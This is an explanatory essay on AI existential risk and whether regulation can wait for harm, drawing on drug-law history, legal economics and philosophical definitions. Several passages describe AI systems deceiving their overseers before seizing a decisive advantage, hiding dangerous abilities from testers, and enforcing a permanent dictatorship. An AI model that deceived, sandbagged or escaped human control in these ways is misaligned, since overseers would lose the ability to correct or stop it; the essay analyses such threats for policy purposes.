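# Existential risk from AI and the limits of regulating after harm

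## How regulation usually follows harm

Safety regulations are laws that limit how much danger an activity, such as selling medicines or running an airline or nuclear plant, may pose to other people. Governments have written many of them after accidents. In July 2017 Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, told a meeting of US state governors in Rhode Island that artificial intelligence (AI) should be an exception. His central claim was that "by the time we are reactive with AI regulation, it's too late" (Morris, 2017, *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'*).

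In the interview transcribed in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*, Musk said that normally many bad things happen, the public protests, and years later a government sets up an agency over the opposition of the companies concerned. He thought this had been tolerable for car accidents, air crashes, faulty drugs and bad food, which hurt some people without endangering society as a whole. But he considered AI an existential risk, meaning one whose bad outcome would wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Musk also argued that a company that slows down alone expects its rivals to crush it, so a regulator has to make every company pause until the regulator is satisfied that it is safe to continue. This second argument would apply to a race to develop any dangerous product, even one that didn't threaten extinction.

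The governors wanted to know what they were supposed to regulate. Doug Ducey of Arizona, a Republican who had spent much of his time in office cutting rules, was surprised that Musk wanted regulation "before we know exactly what we're dealing with", according to WPSU's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Ducey was also unsure what policymakers could do besides push for a slowdown, Higgins reported in *Arizona Governor Doug Ducey questions Musk over creation of new rules statement*. When Ducey and John Hickenlooper of Colorado pressed for specifics, Musk answered that government should first understand the technology better, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors*. A few weeks later, Korosec (2017) quoted Musk distinguishing insight from oversight and denying that he wanted to halt AI development. Musk had asked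 the governors both for an agency that would only study AI and for one with the much greater power to order every company to pause, but he had not said how a state would get from one to the other.

Hickenlooper was more receptive. In an NPR interview carried by WPSU, he gave a reason for moving early: once an industry exists, a new rule takes something away from somebody who already has it. Several AI specialists thought the discussion premature. In *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* (Scharping, 2017), the computer scientist Toby Walsh cited a survey of 300 researchers, most of whom expected machines as smart as humans to be at least 50 years away. Walsh still wanted governments to regulate existing AI because of its biased algorithms, its uses in weapons and its effects on privacy. The writer Martin Ford put the danger 30 to 50 years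 off and worried about losing ground to China. Those replies came five years before ChatGPT, and legislators can no longer assume they have that long. Ducey's question is still relevant because it does not depend on when the danger arrives.

In July 2026 Musk still wanted the most advanced models reviewed before release, but by rival laboratories instead of the regulator he had called for in 2017. The laboratories would review one another's models, with government as a last resort, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*.

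### Passing a rule and applying it

Musk's complaint conflates two kinds of delay. The first is reactive lawmaking, in which a legislature passes a rule only after the harm it addresses has happened. The second is regulation after harm, which lawyers call *ex post*, in which a rule already exists but takes effect only once damage has occurred, as with lawsuits, fines and recalls. The alternative to *ex post* regulation is regulation in advance, or *ex ante*, which a person or company must satisfy before an activity begins or continues, whether or not anyone has been harmed.

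Regulation can be late because a law is passed after harm has occurred, because the law applies only once a product is in use, or both. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 was late in both ways. Congress passed it after journalists had exposed dangerous patent medicines, and it gave officials little to do until a product was on sale and people were taking it. A legislature can also pass a law early that applies only after harm has occurred. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2024) describes a European Commission proposal of this sort, which would extend product liability to software and AI systems. It accompanied the Commission's proposed AI Act, whose main duties apply before a system reaches the market.

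Scholars of regulation usually have in mind the first delay, the one before a legislature acts. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) calls it a commonplace among them that new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. Its examples include Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle*, which made it easier to pass the 1906 Act, and the gas leak at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. But a rule adopted because of a disaster may still require evidence before anyone else gets hurt, as US drug law has since 1938.

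### Two drug disasters and the laws that followed

Under the 1906 Act, a manufacturer did not have to submit anything to the government before selling a drug. Officials had to prove that a label was false before they could take the product off the market. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) gives the example of Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed that a former shirt salesman promoted as a treatment for diabetes. The government took the seller to court and produced the death certificates of diabetics who had used Banbar, but the jury found for the seller.

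In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that worked well against streptococcal infections, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, as Ballentine (1981) recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, but did not test its toxicity, and no law required it to. The first of 633 shipments went out in early September. On 11 October the American Medical Association received reports of deaths in Tulsa, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) learned of them three days later. The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the drug, and with state and local officials they recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons made. The remaining six gallons or so killed over 100 people in 15 states, many of them children. Meadows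 gives the toll as 107, and *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* counts 105.

The seizures rested on a technicality. The FDA could charge misbranding because "elixir" implied a solution in alcohol and this product contained none. If the label had read "solution", Ballentine notes, the agency would have had no legal authority to recover the drug. One of the prosecutions ended in a guilty plea and a fine of $9,300, according to FDA's *Adulteration and misbranding of Elixir Sulfanilamide*.

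A bill to replace the 1906 Act had been stuck in Congress since 1933. The deaths led Congress to add a section requiring manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, and to pass the bill. President Roosevelt signed it as the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938. But if the FDA did nothing for 60 days, the drug could go on sale anyway.

Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave for morning sickness, tested the 1938 rule. The drug was on open sale in West Germany from 1957 to 1961. The country had no effective drug law, and thalidomide injured some 5,000 children there, out of at least 10,000 worldwide, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*. In the United States, the company that wanted to sell it had to apply first. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, refused the application because the safety evidence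 was more anecdotal than clinical, as FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* recounts, and the drug stayed off the American market in those years. The same page links 17 births of deformed infants in the United States to the drug. The two countries differed in other ways too, but the rule Congress had passed two decades earlier, in response to other deaths, accounts for much of this very large gap.

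Those 17 births happened because the rule applied only to sales. The company had already distributed thalidomide to 1,200 physicians without the FDA's knowledge. Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* estimates that about 20,000 American patients had taken it by 1962 in what amounted to an unregulated trial.

Public anger over thalidomide led both houses of Congress to pass the Kefauver-Harris Amendments unanimously in October 1962. Manufacturers now had to prove through adequate and well-controlled studies that a drug was effective as well as safe, and had to report serious side effects after sale. Subjects in those studies had to give informed consent. Companies could no longer sell a new drug just because the FDA had not objected; they had to wait for its approval. As in 1938, a bill already existed. Senator Estes Kefauver had opened hearings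 in 1959, mainly about drug prices and extravagant advertising, and after thalidomide he reintroduced his legislation with safety provisions that the FDA had drafted. In both 1938 and 1962, much of the thinking behind the law came before the public outcry, but the disasters won the votes to pass it and prompted some of its provisions.

### Where the main instruments sit on a timeline

In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gives a general account of when law should step in. He distinguishes three points at which an authority can act. It can act before anyone does the dangerous thing, for instance by refusing permission to run a nuclear plant. It can act after someone has done it, whether or not it caused harm, as when it fines a hotel for having no sprinklers. Or it can act only after harm has occurred, such as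 a fire at the hotel.

| Instrument | When it acts | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Before the activity | Forbids the activity outright | Certain social scoring by public authorities, in the EU's AI Act |
| Prior approval (licensing) | Before the activity | Forbids the activity until an authority permits it | New drugs in the United States since 1962 |
| Standards and testing | Before and during the activity | Sets requirements and penalises a breach, whether or not harm follows | Sprinklers in hotels |
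| Monitoring and recall | During the activity | Gathers reports of trouble and pulls the product back | The search for Massengill's elixir |
| Liability | After harm | Makes the responsible party pay for the damage | A negligence suit after a restaurant fire |

Prohibition, prior approval and standards regulate in advance, while liability applies after harm. Monitoring and recall include both kinds, since a duty to watch and report applies from the first day of sale but a recall usually follows an injury. Usage varies, and the AI Now Institute, a research group that has studied the FDA with AI in mind, uses *ex post* for any rule about outcomes that arise after the activity has started.

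A single industry can be subject to most of these at once. American drug companies need prior approval, follow manufacturing standards, report adverse events and sometimes withdraw products they have been selling for years. Meadows explains that approval alone is not enough because clinical trials cannot predict all of a drug's effects. Critics also long complained that FDA reviews were too slow, and in 1992 Congress introduced company fees so that the agency could hire more staff and review drugs faster. Separate programmes now give people with life-threatening illnesses earlier access to drugs, based on less evidence.

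### Why societies wait

Regulation waits for harm partly because of inertia and the industry resistance that Musk mentioned, but there are also good reasons to wait. Shavell sets out the main one, which is that regulators may lack information about risk beforehand. If a regulator cannot tell how likely anyone is to step on an exposed live wire, any fine for exposing it will be a guess. A penalty for an injury requires no such guess, because the injury is itself evidence that the wire was dangerous. Early intervention also tends to restrict harmless conduct. If the police cannot tell which gun owners will threaten somebody, it may be better to punish those who brandish a weapon than to stop everyone from carrying one. The argument reverses when the state knows more than the people it regulates. If officials know that an insecticide causes cancer and its users do not, the threat of a later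 penalty will not change anyone's behaviour, and the state may do better to ban the insecticide.

Waiting until harm occurs also makes enforcement cheaper. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, illustrates this with a hypothetical restaurant. A sprinkler system costs $2,000 and lowers the long-run risk of fire from 4 per cent to 1 per cent. A fire does $100,000 of damage, so the system prevents an average of $3,000 in losses and is worth buying. Checking whether a restaurant has one costs $500.

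In Shavell's model, inspecting every restaurant for sprinklers costs $500 per restaurant. Under a negligence rule, a court checks for sprinklers only after a fire. Owners still install them, because a system costs $2,000, while going without carries a 4 per cent chance of paying $100,000, an average loss of $4,000. Only 1 per cent of restaurants with sprinklers burn, so the court's checks cost an average of $5 per restaurant. Random inspections would cost less than universal ones, but the negligence rule keeps its advantage in the model. The result depends on owners being able to pay for all the damage and victims being able to prove what caused the fire. Shavell identifies both conditions as weak points and concludes that societies should use regulation and lawsuits together.

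Fear of blocking useful products has influenced regulation most in digital technology. Kretschmer and colleagues write that "technology first, then regulation" has been the received wisdom in the West, with nuclear technology and human cloning among the few exceptions. Since the 1990s, legislators have generally held internet companies liable only for an actual breach of law, such as keeping material online after learning that it is illegal. Legislators thought that treating the companies as publishers would hold back new services. Kretschmer and colleagues would make liability the key mechanism for regulating AI as well, because they think it gives developers a reason to know what data went into a system and how to retrain it after a breach.

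These reasons defend two different kinds of delay. Ducey objected to passing a rule too soon. Shavell's restaurant example supports a rule that applies only after harm, which a legislature could pass before the first fire. The argument from information supports both delays, but it depends on early accidents being a fair guide to later ones, which is doubtful for the most advanced AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved the problem of identifying possible events that have no historical precedent, given that databases of past incidents are not representative.

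### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Unlike older AI, which did one job, these models can write, program and carry out long tasks in many fields. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and a company may use a model internally well before the public sees it, which is called internal deployment. Some researchers fear mass-casualty misuse, such as a person using a model to help make a biological weapon. Others worry more about loss of control, in which an autonomous system pursues aims its operators did not choose and they can no longer stop it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes that older high-risk industries developed their safety practices by learning from accidents, and argues that irreversible or global harm would remove the feedback this learning depends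 on. It adds that abilities may grow faster than safeguards, that a model might conceal a dangerous ability from its testers, and that competition may push developers to put speed first. These are claims about what could happen, and people who expect ordinary regulation to cope dispute how likely they are.

A government that takes existential risk from AI seriously still has to decide which of two delays is unacceptable, and under what conditions. It could legislate now but rely on liability, which applies only after damage is done. Or it could wait to legislate until a recoverable catastrophe, one after which humanity could rebuild and change its rules, and then require evidence of safety in advance, as Congress did for new drugs in 1938.

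## What makes a risk existential

The term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wanted to separate disasters that humanity could recover from and those it could not. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines such a risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The paper sorts risks by scope, meaning how many people are in danger, and by intensity, meaning how badly each of them would suffer. Scope can be personal, local or global. Intensity is endurable if the victims could recover or find ways to cope, and terminal if the harm would kill them or cripple their lives for good. Existential risks are both global and terminal. A life sentence in prison is terminal but personal, a genocide is terminal but local, and a worldwide recession is global but endurable.

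Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, refined the wording. The extinction now had to be "premature", since humanity will eventually die out anyway, and the potential had to be for "desirable future development". The new grid also extended scope through time, from a single person to almost all future generations. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, a definition quoted by Greaves (2023) in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, describes three forms. Humanity could die out, civilisation could collapse and never recover, or civilisation could survive but stay locked into a terrible form.

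### Four conditions

A risk is global in scope if it endangers all of humanity, including people not yet born. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that began on Earth, so descendants who had evolved into another species would still count. A genocide is not global in this sense, even though it destroys everything for its victims.

Damage is permanent if nobody could later put it right. Permanence is separate from the amount of harm, as Greaves shows with a deliberately unrealistic case. A sadist creates an enormous number of people this century who live in torment, and then he dies and life returns to normal. With enough victims, the harm would be as great as extinction's, but the people who came afterwards could still build a good future. Greaves considers adding an explicit permanence condition to exclude such cases.

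The loss must also be drastic. Burning a Picasso is a permanent loss, but Bostrom classes it as imperceptible in his later grid. Greaves draws the line at a large fraction of the future's value and accepts that any exact figure is arbitrary, so either 50 or 90 per cent would do.

The last condition is a probability, judged on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know it could not have. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, because the people deciding whether to go ahead could not be sure of that. The later paper compares this to a cave that may contain a hungry lion. If you cannot tell, it is unsafe for you to enter, even if the cave turns out to be empty. Even when experts calculate that the chance of a disaster is one in a billion, the chance that they have made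 a serious mistake is probably much higher, and most of the real risk may come from such a mistake.

Almost any new technology meets this standard, because each carries some possibility of disaster that nobody can rule out. Calling a risk existential describes how bad the outcome would be. Its likelihood still has to be estimated, and for AI that likelihood is widely disputed. In a footnote to the 2002 paper, Bostrom accepts that people must act on what they know, but warns that stronger precautionary principles, such as rules about who bears the burden of proof, can easily become too simple.

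### Six test cases

| Case | Deaths | Could humanity recover? | Existential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills a tenth of humanity | Over 800 million | Very probably | No |
| A limited nuclear war | Possibly many millions | Very probably | No |
| A world dictatorship lasts ten years | Could be few or many | Yes | No, unless it prepares a permanent one |
| AI makes a world dictatorship permanent | Could be few or many | No | Yes |
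| Civilisation collapses | Possibly billions | Uncertain | Depends on the chance of recovery |
| People gradually lose all influence | Possibly none | Not if the loss is irreversible | Yes, if irreversible |

A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be a global catastrophe. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) gives a 10 per cent loss of life as a typical threshold for that label. But most people would survive, along with their knowledge and institutions. Bostrom points out that the 1918 influenza and both world wars hardly show on a graph of world population. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everybody. Parfit believed that most people see the greatest difference between peace and the first war. He saw it between the two wars, because the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion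 years and only the second war would end human history.

For the same reason, Bostrom's 2002 paper excludes a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, though it notes that such a war could be terminal for the cities attacked. It also excludes a Nazi-style world empire that lasts a decade, but that is easier to judge afterwards than at the time. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought, describes a dictator who secures power for only ten years, uses that time to find ways to keep it for another twenty, and during those twenty years acquires artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The dictator could then make the regime permanent.

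AGI might make a tyranny permanent because it could replace the people earlier tyrannies depended on, who age, change their minds and sometimes disobey. An AI system told to enforce a constitution could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and reload the original to check that its goals had not drifted. No one has built such a regime, and to last it would have to keep its computers running and prevent any rival from arising. The claim that it would be permanent is therefore a forecast about technology and politics.

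The collapse is the hardest case to classify. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, found that Bostrom's wording gives no clear answer when recovery is possible but unlikely. They imagine a totalitarian regime that humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. Calling this an existential catastrophe seems odd if people do escape, because the loss was not permanent, but denying it seems just as odd, because people have the same reasons to prevent such a regime as to prevent extinction. They therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. The expected value of the future is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability.

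Greaves develops this into a formula. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V given C] > α × (E[V] − E[V given X])

where V is the value of the future, X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is the large fraction. (Greaves goes on to refine what "given" means, so that merely learning about a catastrophe does not count as one.) Suppose that after a collapse the survivors have a probability r of rebuilding a civilisation as good as the one they lost, and that failing to rebuild would be as bad as extinction. The collapse then destroys a share 1 − r of the expected value. If α is 50 per cent, the collapse is existential when the chance of recovery is below one half. If α is 90 per cent, it is existential only when the chance is below one in ten.

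Nobody knows what r would be. Bostrom mentions that survivors might lack easily mined coal and oil, but that remaining records of our technology would help them. The later paper predicts that civilisation would eventually rebuild even after a global thermonuclear war, and says that anyone who disagrees should explain what would prevent it.

A catastrophe that kills more people can therefore be easier to recover from than one that kills fewer, and the chance of recovery matters more for deciding when a law must take effect. After the pandemic, the survivors would still have courts, legislatures and laboratories. They could do what Congress did in 1938 and require evidence of safety before anyone repeated the mistake. Under a permanent dictatorship, nobody outside the regime could change the rules, even if the takeover had killed no one. Regulation after harm requires survivors who are free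 and able to correct what went wrong. Bostrom concludes that trial and error cannot manage existential risks.

### How AI could cause an existential catastrophe

Researchers have discussed loss of control more than any other route. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) summarises the usual version, in which an AI system acts abruptly to gain a decisive advantage, perhaps after deceiving the people in charge of it for a time. This would be a recoverable failure if people could later shut the system down, but existential if nobody ever could, whether or not people died. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a superintelligent AI that takes over but conserves humans, much as humans have conserved giant pandas.

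Another route is misuse, above all someone using AI to engineer a pandemic. Bostrom was worried about engineered viruses as early as 2002, after Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally made a strain of mousepox that killed all the unvaccinated mice it infected and half of the vaccinated ones. To be existential, a human pandemic would have to kill nearly everyone or leave too few survivors to rebuild. Many attacks that fell short of this would still be among the worst events in history, so the risk of engineered pandemics is a reason to regulate AI even for someone who doubts that one could end humanity.

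AI could also help a small group of people seize power and keep it, as in the permanent dictatorship. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024) shows how hard it can be to reduce one danger without adding to another. Governments could use AI surveillance to catch someone engineering a pandemic. A totalitarian regime could use the same tools to find its opponents, and a nuclear power could use them to locate an enemy's hidden missiles, which might undermine deterrence.

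#### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned that people could lose influence gradually, without a coup or a sudden jump in what AI can do. They argue that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI can do most work better and more cheaply, firms that keep humans in charge will lose business to firms that don't, and most income will no longer go to workers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to listen to its citizens. Citizens might try to protect their economic position through politics, but companies that profit from replacing them will spend their growing wealth on influencing policy and public opinion.

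In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich through investments or state payments while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. This version, the last case in the table, might involve no deaths, and the economy would grow fast and be thriving by the usual measures. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer afford basic needs because AI systems had outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues consider even the milder version an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its own goals.

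#### Accumulating damage

A related group of scenarios ends in a disaster with many causes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes lesser disruptions that weaken a society's resilience until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises a detailed version by Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic upheaval and violations of rights build up until society collapses irreversibly, though none of them would be fatal alone.

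Liu and colleagues call such slow or indirect routes "boring apocalypses". They treat existential risk as the product of a hazard (an outside source of danger), a vulnerability (a weakness in society) and exposure (the contact between the two). On this view, a law that makes AI models safer reduces the hazard but does not strengthen the weak institutions that could turn a modest shock into a collapse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* likewise suggests that if AI displaces workers, much of the risk management would have to focus downstream, on how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their needs.

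#### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička doubts that people would drift into catastrophe without resisting. In Jedlička's reading, the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but none that would counter the decline. Both scenarios leave out how people interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist, and so underestimate the chance of serious social conflict. Jedlička expects the future to branch, reverse or change abruptly, possibly because people fear advanced AI before it arrives.

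Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They say that people might notice the process and still fail to stop it, because AI would be weakening the economic and political tools they would need to resist. Neither side can measure how strong the resistance would be. Jedlička's objection seems most convincing for the early stages, while employers still need workers and governments still need their votes and taxes. It is weaker for later stages if that dependence disappears.

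Gradual scenarios also fit poorly with the argument that one failure could be unrecoverable. A slow decline would give legislatures many chances to respond and to treat early harms as warnings. But there might never be an event like the Massengill poisonings to prompt a new law, or a single company that an injured person could sue. Rapid growth might also hide the problem. Licensing individual AI models would not necessarily help, since a country could lose control of its future through many uses of AI that were each legal and safe.

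### Whose idea of potential?

Cremer and Kemp object that "potential" makes one group's ideal future look like a neutral standard. They trace Bostrom's definitions to what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines the hope that technology will transform human beings, the aim of maximising total well-being, and the view that the far future matters most. Bostrom's later paper classes survival without ever reaching "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible productive power and control over nature, as an existential catastrophe. Few voters would accept the implication Cremer and Kemp point out, that a billion years of sustainable and equal societies without major technological progress would belong in the same category as extinction.

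Ord leaves open what humanity's "potential" is and proposes that humanity first make itself safe, then take time to decide what future it wants. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell whether humanity is safe before deciding which futures would be a disaster. Bostrom concedes that the concept of existential risk is partly a matter of values. He argues that because people are unsure what is ultimately worth having, they should keep their options open and improve their ability to choose well. Keeping options open helps, but some options exclude others. Some people think faster technological progress would make humanity safer, while others consider it the main danger.

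The objection is strong against treating technological stagnation as a catastrophe, but much weaker against the outcomes that matter most for AI law. Cremer and Kemp themselves think most people could agree that extinction is bad, and they suggest listing dystopias that most value systems would reject. A permanent world tyranny would surely be on that list. Relative disempowerment is more contentious, because some people might accept rule by machines in exchange for comfort. A legislature that treated it as an existential catastrophe would be making a judgement about the value of self-government, and it should say so.

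### Can anyone know that a loss is permanent?

Extinction aside, nobody could confirm by waiting that a loss is permanent. Greaves describes a world dictatorship that AI has made unbreakable, although only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else supports a resistance movement and reasonably hopes to win. They might go on hoping for the rest of history. If the law allowed a response only once people had proof that a loss was permanent, it would never allow one in this case.

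Defining "permanent" as strictly impossible to recover from would not work either. Greaves notes that even extinction might not qualify, because a random quantum fluctuation could in theory bring everyone back. Greaves thinks a dictatorship's takeover would still be an existential catastrophe if the regime had about a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown. On the expected-value definition, such a takeover destroys about 99 per cent of the value of the future, provided that life under the regime is worth as little as extinction.

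Regulators then have to estimate how likely a loss is to be permanent, just as they estimate the chance of a nuclear meltdown before one happens. They can check forecasts about reactors or drugs against experience, but nobody has seen a global lock-in. Cremer and Kemp ask how likely permanence has to be, and how large the loss, before a risk counts as existential. The definitions do not give these thresholds, so a law that used the term would have to set its own or, better, name the specific outcomes it was meant to prevent.

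### Catastrophes that humanity could survive

Cremer and Kemp also doubt that anyone can neatly separate existential risks from other global catastrophes. Nobody understands society well enough to predict which disasters it would recover from, and even a disaster it recovered from could leave it less able to withstand the next. A regulator that prepared only for extinction could not reliably tell which risks to prepare for.

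Focusing only on existential risk can also lead to bad policy. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives a hypothetical example in which forming a strong world government would reduce the chance of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 per cent to zero, but would make the future 5 per cent less valuable for ever, because of lost diversity and tighter control over citizens. If a good future is worth 100, its expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it, yet a rule of minimising existential risk would favour the world government. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that lasting harms can matter a great deal without being drastic, and that safety measures can cause them.

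Governments have long regulated in advance against harms that do not threaten the whole species. The 1938 drug law followed about a hundred deaths, and governments license nuclear plants although no reactor accident could end humanity. If AI could help cause a pandemic that killed 800 million people, that would be a strong reason to demand evidence of safety beforehand, provided the requirement did more good than harm. Legislators could still pass the law after a recoverable catastrophe of this size, but hundreds of millions of people would already have died.

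## The argument that there is no second attempt

People usually manage danger by trial and error. In the 2002 paper that defined existential risk, Bostrom described this approach as "see what happens, limit damages, and learn from experience". He called it unworkable for existential risks because nobody would be able to learn from the error. He proposed instead to anticipate new kinds of threat and take decisive preventive action, accepting its moral and economic drawbacks.

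Applied to AI regulation, the argument has five premises:

1. Regulation improves mainly by learning from failures.
2. An existential failure leaves nobody able to learn from it and change the rules.
3. AI could fail in that way.
4. Smaller failures will not reliably teach the lesson first.
5. Rules set in advance could lower the risk.

The conclusion is that governments should set some rules for AI before the first serious failure. Strictly, this follows only if those rules would do more good than harm, which the five premises do not establish. The most serious objections concern the last two premises.

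### Learning from failure

Bostrom draws on history to argue that people learn about danger from failures. Poisonous foods, car accidents, epidemics and industrial disasters have all struck many times, and people formed their attitudes to risk by coping with them. The American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 fit this pattern, but they also show that a failure can either reveal a cause nobody knew about or persuade a legislature to act on what specialists already knew, as the Massengill poisonings did. Experiments can sometimes reveal a cause without a disaster, but it is harder to find a substitute for the public anger that pushes legislatures to act.

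An existential failure would, almost by definition, leave nobody to correct the rules, though this argument is stronger for abrupt failures than for gradual disempowerment.

### Repeated risks

A small risk grows when people take it again and again. Suppose developers release 20 models, and each release has a 1 per cent chance of ruin, independently of the others. The chance of getting through one release is 0.99, and the chance of getting through all 20 is 0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 0.82. The chance of ruin somewhere along the way is therefore about 18 per cent. In general, n releases with a risk p each carry a total risk of

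1 − (1 − p)^n

If each release carried a 1 per cent risk, the cumulative risk would pass one half at the 69th release. To keep the cumulative risk under 1 per cent over 20 releases, each one would have to carry a risk of no more than about 1 in 2,000. The 1 per cent risk per release is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the true figure.

If one new drug in a hundred poisoned people, regulators would study the poisonings and tighten the rules, and the next hundred drugs would be safer. Regulators could not do this after an AI system killed everyone. Anyone alive to look at the record will see only releases that did not kill everyone, whether the risk per release was 1 per cent or zero. Even without this survivorship bias, 20 safe releases would be weak evidence of safety, because a 1 per cent risk per release would produce the same record 82 per cent of the time.

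But the releases may not be independent. If the 1 per cent stands for doubt about a single question, such as whether a training method shared by all 20 models is safe, either the first release is fatal or none is, and the total risk stays at 1 per cent. The total also depends on whether safety improves. If each release were half as risky as the one before, starting from 1 per cent, the total would stay below 2 per cent however many models came out. But developers would have to make that improvement without seeing the failure they were trying to prevent.

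### Could AI fail in this way?

In Bostrom's 2002 example, someone asks a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. The designers had mistakenly let a means become an end. The example assumes that the machine's intellectual advantage would give it the power to do this.

Researchers disagree about how likely any such disaster is. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, cite a survey in which 36 per cent of AI researchers agreed, at least weakly, that AI could cause a disaster on the scale of a full nuclear war within the next century. Humanity might still recover from a disaster of that size. The three philosophers also point out that a superintelligent system might ignore people, much as people ignore ants.

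In September 2026, OpenAI said that AI companies had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. (Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend.) How much a government should give up to prevent an unrecoverable failure depends on how likely that failure is, and OpenAI's statement gives no numerical estimate.

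### Warning shots

A warning shot is a recoverable failure that reveals the cause of a possible unrecoverable one. If warning shots come early and governments act on them, reactive lawmaking could work even against an existential risk, because legislators would be reacting to a smaller disaster.

Bostrom conceded in a footnote that some existential risks have precedents we can learn from. Smaller meteors have hit the Earth, and scientists can use those impacts to estimate the chance of one large enough to wipe out humanity. But he thought most of the serious existential risks have no precedent.

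The hope for warning shots depends on how often recoverable AI failures happen relative to unrecoverable ones, and on how well regulation responds to them. Suppose recoverable failures happen at random, ten times as often as unrecoverable ones, and the first recoverable failure leads to a rule that permanently removes the danger. On average, one in every 11 failures is unrecoverable, so the chance that an unrecoverable failure comes first is 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

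Now suppose that only one warning in five leads to an effective rule. The other four get a few weeks of headlines, or produce a rule that doesn't work. For every unrecoverable failure there are still ten recoverable ones, but only two of them make a difference. The unrecoverable failure now comes before the first effective rule with probability 1/(1 + 2), or 1/3. If r is the number of recoverable failures for each unrecoverable one, and h is the share of them that governments heed, the probability is

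1 / (1 + r × h)

| Recoverable failures per unrecoverable one | All heeded | Half heeded | One in five heeded | One in twenty heeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 71% | 91% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% | 33% | 67% |
| 100 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 17% |

In this model, a hundred warnings that are each heeded one time in ten have the same effect as ten warnings that are always heeded. The percentages give the chance that the unrecoverable failure comes before an effective rule, assuming that one or the other eventually happens. They are not estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity.

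#### What the model assumes

The model's most important assumption is that small and large failures share causes. People can learn about large meteors from small ones because they are the same kind of object, but AI failures may differ more from one another. For example, agents might keep leaking customer data because people leave passwords in public files, while the unrecoverable failure would come from a model that hides its abilities from testers. A legislature could respond to every leak with a sound law on passwords without reducing the larger danger. If half the warnings that governments heeded had unrelated causes, only one recoverable failure in ten would lead to a rule that helped, and the chance of the unrecoverable failure coming before such a rule would rise from 1/3 to 1/2.

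The model also assumes that people notice every failure and that a rule takes effect immediately, though developers may keep releasing AI systems while a legislature debates. It further assumes that one effective rule ends the danger, but a real rule might only reduce it, or might stop working as the technology changes.

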